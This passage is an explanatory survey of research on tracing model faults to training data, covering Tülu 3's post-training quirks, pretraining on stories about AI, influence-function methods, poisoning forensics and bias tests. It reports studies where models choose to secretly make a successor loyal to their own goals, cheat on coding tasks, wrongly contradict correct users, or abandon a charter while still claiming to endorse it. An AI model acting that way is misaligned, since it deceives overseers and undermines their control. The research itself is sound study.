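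In this experiment, "pretraining" also includes architecture and size, because OLMo and T5 differ in these as well as in their training text. The experiment can't separate their effects. It may also understate the role of fine-tuning. To save computing, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a limited set of added weights instead of the whole network, and 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. Their T5 models trained on Flan had an average belief score of 0.10, whereas the original version, which its developers had fine-tuned in full, scored 0.50.

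Itzhak and colleagues also checked six models, based on Llama 2 and Mistral, that other groups had fine-tuned in full. These also grouped by pretrained model, so the main finding doesn't depend on LoRA. It is much less certain to hold for today's largest models, because companies now follow supervised fine-tuning with extensive reinforcement learning, which the study did not test. The study also did not try a fine-tuning set designed to correct a bias, but its results suggest that exchanging one general-purpose set for another won't correct one.

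### From an odd answer back to the training examples

The research institute Ai2 built the language model Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1. If someone asks it when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it may answer that he didn't. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this and several other strange behaviours to particular parts of the fine-tuning data, which Ai2 has published.

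Murray and colleagues start from how developers assemble post-training data, with one collection to teach a model to write code, another to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and another to teach it to correct false assumptions. Each collection has examples of when to do something but seldom of when not to. If the prompts in one collection also happen to share a style, the model may learn the style as its cue. They call this *chunky post-training*. The cue is a shortcut like those in image models, except that it selects a kind of behaviour instead of a label.

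The first step was to find such failures, using a program called SURF. It starts with a description of a fault, such as contradicting users who are right. SURF samples up to five features that a prompt might have, such as being in Russian, and a language model writes a prompt that combines them. Another model scores the tested model's answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. SURF then favours features from the prompts that produced the worst answers, and repeats the process for up to about 20 rounds.

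SURF found faults in every model tested, including commercial ones from late 2025. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. When SURF searched for prompts that trigger such wrongful contradictions, 52% of the 75 final prompts did so in Haiku, 9% in the larger Claude Opus 4.5 and 85% in Tülu 3. These figures come from a search for the worst prompts, so they greatly overstate how often ordinary users would see the fault.

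A second program, TURF, looks for the source. A language model first lists ten features of every prompt and ten of every answer in the training set, and TURF sorts the prompt features into 25,000 clusters of similar meaning. It then takes one faulty answer and goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the features of the answer that make it faulty. One language model lists ten features without knowing what the fault is, because otherwise it tends to write things like "didn't follow instructions". A second model, which does know, picks the most important.
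2. It searches the training answers for the 1,000 features most similar to the one picked.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with those answers and counts how often each cluster of prompt features occurs among them.
4. It assigns each feature of the prompt that caused the trouble to a cluster. The feature whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

SURF had found, for instance, that Tülu 3 sometimes writes code when asked an ordinary question in elaborate language, a link nobody had meant to teach it. For the feature "provides extensive code examples", TURF found that 831 of the 1,000 matches had prompts with highly formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of these uses are in a single coding collection, codealpaca.

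A small number of training examples can be enough to change a model's behaviour. Ai2 used only 220 of about 940,000 prompts to teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it, but the model sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

TURF finds associations, which may not be causal. Its count also does not adjust for how common a feature is in the whole training set, so a feature could rank first just because it is common. The "elucidate" explanation is plausible, but Murray and colleagues did not report retraining the model without those prompts to check it.

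For two other habits, Murray and colleagues altered the prompts instead. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics collections, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data. The answers in that collection often use sympy, a Python library. Tülu 3 can't run sympy, so it makes up the results. When the researchers added LaTeX to new problems without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often and its accuracy fell. They also rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while another model, Qwen2-7B, hardly changed.

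Both experiments confirm a condition that triggers the behaviour. The link to the training data is still an inference, though a good one, since the triggers are just what one would predict from inspecting the data.

### Removing the examples and balancing them

The lightning rod example was properly tested by retraining. Tülu 3's data include coconot, a collection of about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to resist false or unreasonable requests. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something he did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the sample answers correct the mistake. No comparable set of questions teaches the model to accept that someone invented a thing when he did. A model can therefore answer all 250 correctly by always denying that the person named was the inventor.

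Murray and colleagues trained models on data that varied in the number of these corrections and the number of added questions about true inventions, which received normal answers. They then measured how often each model denied true inventions. The rate fell when they removed the corrections, and also when they kept the corrections but added questions about true inventions. Every model still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so neither change did much to weaken the behaviour the corrections were meant to teach.

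Removing the examples gives stronger evidence about the cause than adding true cases, which only counteracts the cause. Removing 250 examples from 940,000 hardly changes the size of the training set, so a shortage of data can't explain the improvement. The errors also changed with the dose, which differences between seeds would be unlikely to produce.

In another set of runs, Murray and colleagues also removed the rest of coconot, and the model denied true inventions less often in general. They take this as a sign that different parts of the data interact. But the general rate would also fall if the 250 examples and the rest of coconot each contributed to it independently. Either way, a developer who deletes only the examples that match the fault may leave some of its cause in place.

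Murray and colleagues ran an even cleaner test on a harmless habit. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". This phrase occurs in more than 100,000 training examples, including 93% of those with this two-part form. They deleted only the phrase from the examples, so the number of problems and the mathematics stayed the same. A model trained without the phrase never used it, so pretraining alone was not enough to cause the habit. When the training data mixed edited and unedited examples, the model used the phrase at a rate that followed its share of the data.

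These results concern only supervised fine-tuning, because TURF searched only the data from that stage and the retrained models did not go through the full reinforcement learning that followed in the real Tülu 3. Ai2 published copies of the model after each stage, so Murray and colleagues could follow three other habits through the later training. Some became stronger and some weaker, with no pattern they could predict, but they generally did not disappear. The ablations are therefore good evidence of where a habit starts, but poor evidence of how strong it will be in the final model.

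Making a model larger doesn't seem to remove the problem. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, all fine-tuned on the same data. Murray and colleagues compared them on three habits, such as giving very short answers to questions in Malay. The smallest version showed the habits most consistently, but all three had clearly learned them. The invention experiment didn't include this comparison. Haiku's trouble with arithmetic looks like the same kind of failure, but outsiders can't confirm that it has the same kind of cause, because Anthropic has not published the training data.

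### Stories about AI in the pretraining text

The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people, seize resources or refuse to be shut down. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this writing, and then told that it is an AI assistant, will predict that it should act the same way. They call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*, where misalignment means pursuing aims that conflict with the developers' aims. Tice and colleagues tested the idea by training four models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, using training data that differed mainly in its content about AI.

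Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Another language model wrote the questions from texts about AI safety. For the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, they also generated training documents, such as news reports and stories in which an AI faces a similar choice, but they generated none for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

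| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is striking because the added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Part of the fall could have come from training on the same situations that appear in the test. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions suggests this is not the whole explanation, although those questions have the same form and cover similar dangers.

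The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. A model guessing between two options, presented in both orders, would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. The 45% and 51% rates are close to that, so they may reflect weak preferences more than harmful ones. Adding documents about misaligned AI made no difference on the textbook questions. Removing discussion of AI lowered the rates, but the filter took out neutral and favourable discussion along with the alarming stories. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, which Tice and colleagues replaced with repeats of the rest.

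They could not afford to repeat any run with another seed, so their error bars show only the variation from rewording the questions. Seed variance is very unlikely to explain a change of 36 points, but it could explain the 6-point rise from adding documents about misaligned AI.

All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by training on comparisons between answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the well-behaved examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on extra misaligned examples now also did better than the ordinary one. It should have done worse if stories about bad AI simply taught bad conduct. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

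They also found that the good examples didn't have to be there from the start. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of training before fine-tuning gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were added throughout. Researchers could therefore test the idea on larger models with much less compute, by starting from a finished pretrained model. This kind of training, between pretraining and post-training, is called *midtraining*.

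### Tests on larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a partial replication on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model released in 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about misaligned AI. A third copy received neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. They received no safety training, which might have masked differences between them.

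On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. On tests of conversation, the model trained on good examples and the model trained on bad examples mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tests that required the models to carry out tasks, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three did not differ significantly on average.

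Without the control copy, which was trained on documents about bad conduct, the researchers might have credited the better conversation scores to the good conduct in the other documents. But the documents about bad conduct had much the same effect, so the topic may matter more than whether the conduct described is good or bad. OpenAI describes the results as early. They cover one set of documents added at one stage of training, and about 340 million tokens may have been too few.

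Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested models with up to about 110 billion weights in an invented setting where a model assigns ships to trade routes. They used midtraining to teach models either to follow a charter of rules or to maximise profit, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both aims lead to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after midtraining on the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time after midtraining on profit.

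This supports the idea that earlier training can determine how a model interprets ambiguous examples. But the effect was fragile. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with cases in which profit takes priority over the charter, the model midtrained on the charter followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so questioning it would not have exposed the change.

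The models also followed rules that appeared in midtraining but not in fine-tuning only in part. Midtraining raised the largest model's compliance with such rules from 19% to 53%. In a smaller model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8 points when reinforcement learning without written reasoning came next instead.

A game about ships is very different from an AI deciding whether to deceive its developers, so this isn't a replication of Tice and colleagues' result. But together with OpenAI's findings, it gives good reason to doubt that the fall from 45% to 9% would carry over to the behaviour of a large commercial model. Tice and colleagues also found that their documents did not prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. O'Brien,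 one of their co-authors, has since reported modestly positive results with a different intervention, but he does not consider it ready for production.

Two differences may explain why pretraining outweighed fine-tuning in Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, while 164 fine-tuning examples outweighed midtraining here. The fine-tuning sets that Itzhak and colleagues exchanged were not aimed at cognitive biases, whereas the 164 examples showed exactly the choice in question, as did the 250 corrections about inventions. Midtraining is also far shorter than pretraining. A developer who finds a strange habit should therefore first search the fine-tuning data for a small group of examples that demonstrate it, which is much cheaper than a new pretraining run. If the search finds such examples, removing them and fine-tuning again will test whether they caused the habit.

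## Estimating which training examples were responsible

Developers can test a suspected cause by retraining, but they first need to identify one. Removing each of the pedestrian detector's 100,000 training images in turn and retraining would take 100,000 runs, and more with repeats to account for seed variance. *Training-data attribution* avoids those runs by giving each training example a score that estimates how much it contributed to a given output, such as the failure to detect the man in the dark coat. The developers can then inspect the images with the highest scores.

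### The influence function

Statisticians developed the best-known method, influence functions, in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets and linear models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to machine learning. The method estimates how a trained model's weights would change if one training example were removed.

The calculation uses two quantities, the gradient and the Hessian. An example's loss is its part of the training objective, and it is high when the model does badly on that example. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one number for each weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The *Hessian* measures curvature. It is a table of how fast each number in the gradient of the average loss changes as each weight changes. Where the curvature is high, a small shift in the weights soon makes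 the model worse on the other examples, so those examples keep the weights from moving far.

Koh and Liang's derivation has four steps:

1. Training has found the weights θ at which the average loss over all n examples is lowest. The gradient of the average loss is therefore zero there.
2. Now let one example, z, count for a little more, by an amount ε. The best weights shift to the point where the gradient of the average loss plus ε times the gradient of z's loss is zero.
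3. If the weights shift by a small amount Δ, the gradient of the average loss goes from zero to about HΔ, where H is the Hessian. So HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, where ∇L(z) is the gradient of z's loss, and Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
4. Each example makes up 1/n of the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. This gives

Δ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The formula is easy to check on a model with a single weight. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the loss for each number z is ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, which is 2. For the number 5, the gradient is θ − z = 2 − 5 = −3. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 when θ rises by 1. The estimated change in θ from removing the 5 is therefore ¼ × 1 × (−3) = −0.75. The mean of the other three numbers is 1, so the true change is −1.

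The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all four examples, although only three remain to determine θ. The exact answer divides −3 by 3 instead of 4. With a training set of 100,000 numbers, the same method would be off by only 0.001%.

Koh and Liang multiply the shift in the weights by the gradient of the loss on the test example to estimate how much the model's loss on that example would change if z had been absent. The Hessian is the main obstacle for a large network, since a million weights give it a trillion entries. Koh and Liang never write it out, because the calculation needs only its product with certain vectors, which a computer can work out directly.

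Koh and Liang compared these estimates with the results of retraining. For a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. They also tested a small neural network, with 2,616 weights, that had not finished training, which breaks the assumption in step 1. Among the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. But they retrained the network each time from the weights it had already reached, so this test left out most of the seed variance that training from scratch would add.

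Koh and Liang also planted a fault in the training data and looked for it. Their model predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. They removed 20 of the other 21, so that three of the four remaining children had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. When they scored the training records for one of these errors, the four children had scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest. The problem would not have been obvious from the model's coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one that marks children.

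### Datamodels and TRAK

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did the retraining instead of avoiding it. They trained 300,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 training pictures, giving each network a random half of the pictures. For every test picture, they recorded the margin by which each network preferred the correct class to the best wrong one. They then fitted a formula that predicts this margin from nothing but the list of training pictures that the network saw:

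predicted margin = constant + sum of the scores of the training pictures present.

The fitting procedure pushes most scores to zero, on the assumption that only a few training pictures matter for any one test picture. Although the formula is much simpler than the training process, the correlation between predicted and actual average margins was above 0.99 on new random halves. The scores also predicted the effect of deliberate deletions. For about half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 chosen training pictures, or 0.4% of the collection, was enough to make the networks get the test picture wrong.

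Each network took 17 seconds to train on one A100 chip, so the 300,000 runs took about 1,400 chip-hours. Repeating this many runs would be impractical for a model that takes days to train.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, estimate similar scores from far fewer trained models:

1. They take a trained network and calculate, for every example, the gradient of the network's output.
2. They compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, g, by multiplying it by a random matrix.
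3. They treat the network as a logistic regression with these numbers as its inputs. Statisticians already have a good formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression.
4. They repeat this for several networks and average the results.

For one network, a simplified form of the score of training example z for a given test example is

g(test)ᵀ (Σ g gᵀ)⁻¹ g(z) × (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the network gives to z's correct label. This has the same structure as the influence function, with the matrix in the middle taking the place of the Hessian. The last factor makes the score small for examples that the network already gets right with confidence. Park and colleagues report that TRAK can be as accurate as datamodels on CIFAR-10 and on a language task, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

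*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) mathematically analyses the errors these shortcuts introduce. It finds that the leave-one-out formula adds almost no error. Treating the network as linear adds a lot, but highly influential examples can still be distinguished from the rest. Compressing the gradients too far can make even these examples indistinguishable. The formal results cover models with fewer weights than training examples, whereas modern networks often have more.

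### How researchers judge the scores

Two pictures that look alike to a person may have little effect on each other in training, so a list of high-scoring pictures can look convincing and still be wrong. Park and colleagues therefore judge a method by how well it predicts the results of retraining. They draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each and record its output on a test example. They also add up the scores of the examples in each subset to get a predicted output. The *linear datamodeling score* is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test examples. It is 1 if the method puts the subsets in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than guessing.

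This is a much better test than looking at pictures, but it has two weaknesses for anyone tracing an error. Rank correlation ignores the size of effects, so a method that estimates every effect at a tenth of its true value can still score 1. The test also removes random subsets, while developers usually want to remove examples that have something in common, such as all the dark scenes from one annotation team. A method that scores well on the test could still be poor at predicting the effect of removing such a group.

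### What the estimates approximate in a deep network

The influence function's derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is rarely true of a deep network. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested the estimates on networks of different sizes. They were fairly accurate for shallow networks, often wrong for very deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on details such as the choice of test examples and the strength of weight decay, a common training setting that keeps weights small.

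These results may partly reflect how researchers check the estimates. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the metrics and procedures used in these checks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) gave the most useful reply to these results, showing that in a deep network the usual calculation approximates something other than retraining.

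In practice, researchers replace the Hessian with a related matrix that is easier to invert, and add a small constant λ, called damping, to its diagonal. With these changes, the formula estimates the effect of starting from the finished weights θₛ and minimising

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖² + εL(z, θ).

Dᵢ measures how far the model's output on training example i has moved from the finished model's output. For squared error, it is half the squared distance between them. The second term penalises changes in the weights. Setting ε to −1/n, as before, pushes the model to do worse on z. The calculation therefore describes the effect of making the finished model partly forget z while changing as little else as possible. Bae and colleagues call this the *proximal Bregman response function*, after the type of distance D uses.

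For the mean of 1, 1, 1 and 5, minimising this expression without damping gives 1, the same answer as retraining. The two answers can differ widely for a deep network, because retraining starts from random weights and may end at very different ones.

I find this reply convincing as an explanation of the failures, but it implies a significant limitation. Developers can decide what to inspect by learning which examples would change the finished model most if it forgot them, but they can't work out from this what the miss rate would have been if they had trained on D′ instead of D.

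### The effect of a group

Most remedies remove or correct many examples at once. The methods described so far estimate a group's effect by adding up the scores of its individual examples, and this sum can be wrong even for a simple model. When θ is the mean of n numbers, the sum of the estimates for a group of k numbers is only (n − k)/n times the actual change in θ from removing them. If the developers remove half the data, θ will change by twice as much as they predicted.

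But in this example the estimates for all groups of the same size are off by the same factor, so they still rank those groups correctly. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that predicted and actual effects were also well correlated across many kinds of group in real datasets, although the errors in size were large. Their mathematical analysis shows that this correlation need not hold in general. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added a correction for large changes to the model, which improved the correlation in linear models.

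Adding up scores is especially misleading for redundant causes such as the five mislabelled cars, because each car's score is near zero, so the sum is too. This is less of a problem with datamodels, because a random half of the training data will often lack some of the five cars.

### Differentiating through the whole of training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) removed much of the approximation. It fixes everything random about training, including the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the final model depends only on the training examples and the weight given to each. It then works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would affect the model's loss on one test example. It estimates the effect of removing a training example by assuming that the loss changes in proportion to the change in weight.

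The researchers tested MAGIC's predictions by dropping random sets of training examples, retraining the model and comparing the results. With 1% of the data dropped, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. For an instruction-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately.

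Part of this difference arises because the methods estimate different things. TRAK and datamodels predict how models trained on the altered data would behave on average, and no such method can predict how one particular model will differ from that average. MAGIC concerns one model with one seed, so it suits questions about a single event. The developers of the pedestrian detector could use it to estimate how their network would have responded to the man in the dark coat if certain images had been left out of the training data.

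MAGIC's predictions are nearly perfect when 1% of the data is missing but less accurate when 20% is missing, because MAGIC approximates a curved response with a straight line. The method also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures don't work this way. Starting from a model already trained for a few hundred steps can fix this, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

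The main drawback is that each test example takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. For one error, this is still 20 to 100 times faster than the older methods on CIFAR-10. But 1,000 errors would take as much computing as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the older methods would need hardly any more than for one error. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) develops the approach further, with the aim of handling many test examples at once.

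### Attribution for large language models in 2026

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They accepted Bae's reinterpretation and tried to estimate the finished model's response. Software for this is now easier to get, including the libraries *dattri-LLM* (2026) and Bergson, but the accuracy of the results is still in doubt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting the data. It also compares the effects of deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same high-scoring examples.

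Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for validation by retraining. MAGIC's result for Gemma-2B is encouraging, but it comes from a short fine-tuning run. If MAGIC still needed as much computation as three to five training runs, explaining one output from one of the 6.9-billion-weight models that Tice and colleagues trained from scratch would take 60,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. TURF, which matches described features instead of gradients, avoids this computation but finds only associations.

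For a large language model, attribution is currently a way to identify training examples that may be responsible for an error. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how much it helps with decisions about pretraining, and that its special value there is explanation. This standard seems sensible because a method with a mediocre correlation could still direct developers to the right part of the data.

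### Deleting the examples that harm one group

Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, used attribution to choose which training examples to delete. In one task, they classified photographs of celebrities as "young" or "old". They built a training set in which most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men, with about 40,000 pictures that fit this pattern and 10,000 that didn't. A network trained on such data can use sex to predict age, which makes it do badly on young men and old women.

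Jain and colleagues calculated TRAK scores for a separate set of pictures whose groups they knew. They averaged the scores within each group and gave more weight to groups on which the model did badly. Each training picture received one number for whether it helped or harmed those groups. They deleted every training picture with a negative number and trained the model again.

| Training on the celebrity photographs | Accuracy for the worst-served group | Needs the group of every training picture? |
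|---|---|---|
| All pictures | 56.7% | No |
| Pictures discarded at random until the groups are equal | 68.5% | Yes |
| All groups given equal weight in training | 75.6% | Yes |
| Pictures with negative scores deleted | 75.6% | No |

Equalising the groups by discarding pictures means losing 30,000 of them. Deleting by score achieved more after removing about 10,000, and deleting the same number at random was less effective, so some pictures in the larger groups do much more harm than others. Equal weighting worked as well as deleting by score, and developers who know every picture's group may prefer it because it is simpler. Scoring also takes a lot of computation, since Jain and colleagues typically averaged TRAK over 100 models, each trained on half of the data, which takes roughly as much computing time as 50 full training runs.

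They also tried the method without group labels. They looked for test pictures whose results depended on different training pictures from the rest, and treated those as the badly served group. On the celebrity photographs, this reached 76.0%. In ImageNet, the same technique separated pictures of tench, a kind of fish, by whether they included a person.

### Tracing an error to tampered data

In *data poisoning*, an attacker slips altered examples into the training set so that the model later makes a particular mistake. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) developed a way for the model's owner to trace such a mistake back to the altered data, given the training set, the model and one input that the model got wrong.

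Influence functions did badly at this. On CIFAR-10, fewer than 69% of the examples they flagged had been altered, and they flagged fewer than 69% of the altered examples. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four chips. Shan and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to the attack needing a critical mass of altered examples, which means each one contributes little.

They search for groups instead:

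1. They estimate how each training example affects the last layer of the network, and use this to divide the examples into two clusters.
2. They fine-tune the model to forget one cluster while keeping what it learned from the rest, which is much faster than retraining.
3. They check how confident the model now is in its wrong answer. If it is at least as confident as before, the mistake didn't depend on that cluster, and they set the cluster aside as innocent.
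4. They divide the remaining examples again and repeat until they can't separate out any more innocent data.

In the four attacks that Shan and colleagues analysed in detail, this took no more than four rounds. They tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 errors for each. In every combination, at least 98.4% of the examples it identified had been altered, and it found at least 96.8% of all the altered examples. The altered examples it missed seem to have contributed little to the attacks. In one attack, where the method found nearly its lowest share of altered examples, removing only the missed ones and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for an equally large random set of altered examples.

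Shan and colleagues put precision first because a false positive could lead to a false accusation. Finding the altered examples doesn't reveal who supplied them, so the owner also needs records of where each example came from. These may point to an unreliable data supplier or a breached server. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that many participants train jointly on their own data, where the aim is to identify the participants responsible.

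I don't expect this to work as well for ordinary errors. Altered examples all serve one purpose, and in these experiments they formed a cluster clearly separate from the rest. Images that annotators labelled carelessly over several months probably don't affect the network in one common way.

### From a ranked list to a cause

Suppose the developers score all 100,000 training images by how much each contributed to the network missing the man in the dark coat, then look at the top 50. In 30 of them, the annotators overlooked a pedestrian in the dark, so those images need new labels. The other 20 show empty streets at night and are labelled correctly. They help the network avoid false alarms, and may rank so high only because the training set has too few night scenes with people in them. Deleting all 50 might well reduce the misses, but it would treat the labelling errors and the possible shortage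 of such scenes as the same problem.

The celebrity photographs show the same mixture. Jain and colleagues found that the kinds of picture with the worst average scores included "young" people with grey hair and "old" people with bushy eyebrows, and many of these pictures had wrong labels. They then deleted every picture of the five worst kinds, even those with good individual scores, and retrained the model. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 56.7% to 68.4%. Developers could explain this deletion to others and look for the labelling mistakes behind it. But it gained only about 12 points, compared with 19 from deleting pictures by their individual scores, so the five descriptions captured only part of what made the pictures harmful.

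The ranking also depends on the model. Koh and Liang trained two models to tell dogs from fish and chose a picture of a fish that both classified correctly. One model relied on training pictures of fish with similar pixels. For the other, a neural network, some of the most helpful training pictures were of dogs. Developers who change the architecture may therefore find that different images are responsible.

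Attribution can only score examples that are in the training set. In the hospital experiment, the four children at the top of the list were real patients with correct records. The model failed because 20 other children were missing, and attribution could not identify them directly. Deleting the three records scored as most harmful would have left the model with only one child to learn from. Finding the right repair would require asking why a dataset of 20,000 patients included only four children, then checking the hospitals' records for the others.

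## Testing causes through inputs and internal components

Developers can test some explanations of an error without changing the training data or retraining the network. They could edit the picture of the man in the dark coat to make his coat light, then run the same network on it. If the network now detects him, the dark coat contributed to the miss. They could also keep the original picture and change some of the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Outsiders can edit inputs too, even when a company gives them no access to its model or data.

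### Faces that differ in one trait

When Muthukumar and colleagues lightened the skin in portraits of dark-skinned women, IBM's gender classifier still made most of its errors. In the parliament portraits of *Gender Shades*, almost no light-skinned women have short hair, so a classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men will do worse on dark-skinned women even if skin tone doesn't affect it. Hair length is much harder to change in a photograph than skin tone. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) instead generated artificial faces to separate traits that go together in the parliament portraits.

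Their generator turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. They used it as follows:

1. They generated 5,000 faces and had online workers rate each one for skin tone, hair length, age and other traits.
2. For each trait, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the rating from the list of numbers. The formula gives a direction in which to shift the numbers, for example to lengthen the hair.
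3. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They adjusted each direction so that moving along it leaves the predicted ratings for the other traits unchanged.
4. From each of 1,000 starting points they made eight faces, one for every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
5. Workers rated these 8,000 faces too. The ratings served as the right answers, because the generator didn't always produce what the researchers had asked for.

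Discarding children, unrealistic faces and ambiguous ones left 5,335 artificial faces. The researchers trained two classifiers on different collections of photographs and tested both. On a copy of the parliament portraits, both did far worse on dark-skinned women than on anyone else. On the artificial faces, both made more errors on women with short hair, but changing the skin tone had no consistent effect.

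The eight faces still differed in ways nobody intended, so Balakrishnan and colleagues also fitted a regression:

log odds of an error = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is 1 if the face has a trait and 0 if it doesn't, and its β estimates the effect of that trait with the other traits held fixed. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, but skin tone had a negligible effect.

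This fits the small effect of lightening the portraits, but hair length seems to matter less for IBM's program, which did worse on dark-skinned women whether their hair was long or short. Different classifiers may rely on different cues. The generator may also have darkened faces without adding other features that are common among African women, since it learned from photographs of mostly white faces.

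Some edits changed more than the researchers intended. When the generator lengthened a man's hair, it often gave him a beard as well. The beard probably helped the classifiers to recognise him as a man, which may be why long hair didn't raise the error rate for men. The workers had rated facial hair, so the regression could allow for it. But the generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed this only after they had collected the ratings, which didn't cover earrings. If the classifiers treat earrings as a sign of a woman, the earrings made the dark-skinned women in this test easier to classify correctly, which could partly explain why skin tone appeared unimportant.

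*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extends the method to face recognition, where the generator must produce several pictures of the same imaginary person. It uses 48,000 pairs of pictures and 555,000 human judgements, some of them about whether two pictures showed the same person.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups announced programs that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected that these programs were using shortcuts (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020). The groups had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources would predict the right answer perfectly.

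DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks on the same kind of data. The COVID-19 images came from a collection of 408 that volunteers had gathered from publications and websites, and the rest from an archive of 112,120 at a single American hospital. The networks did well on new images from these two sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain.

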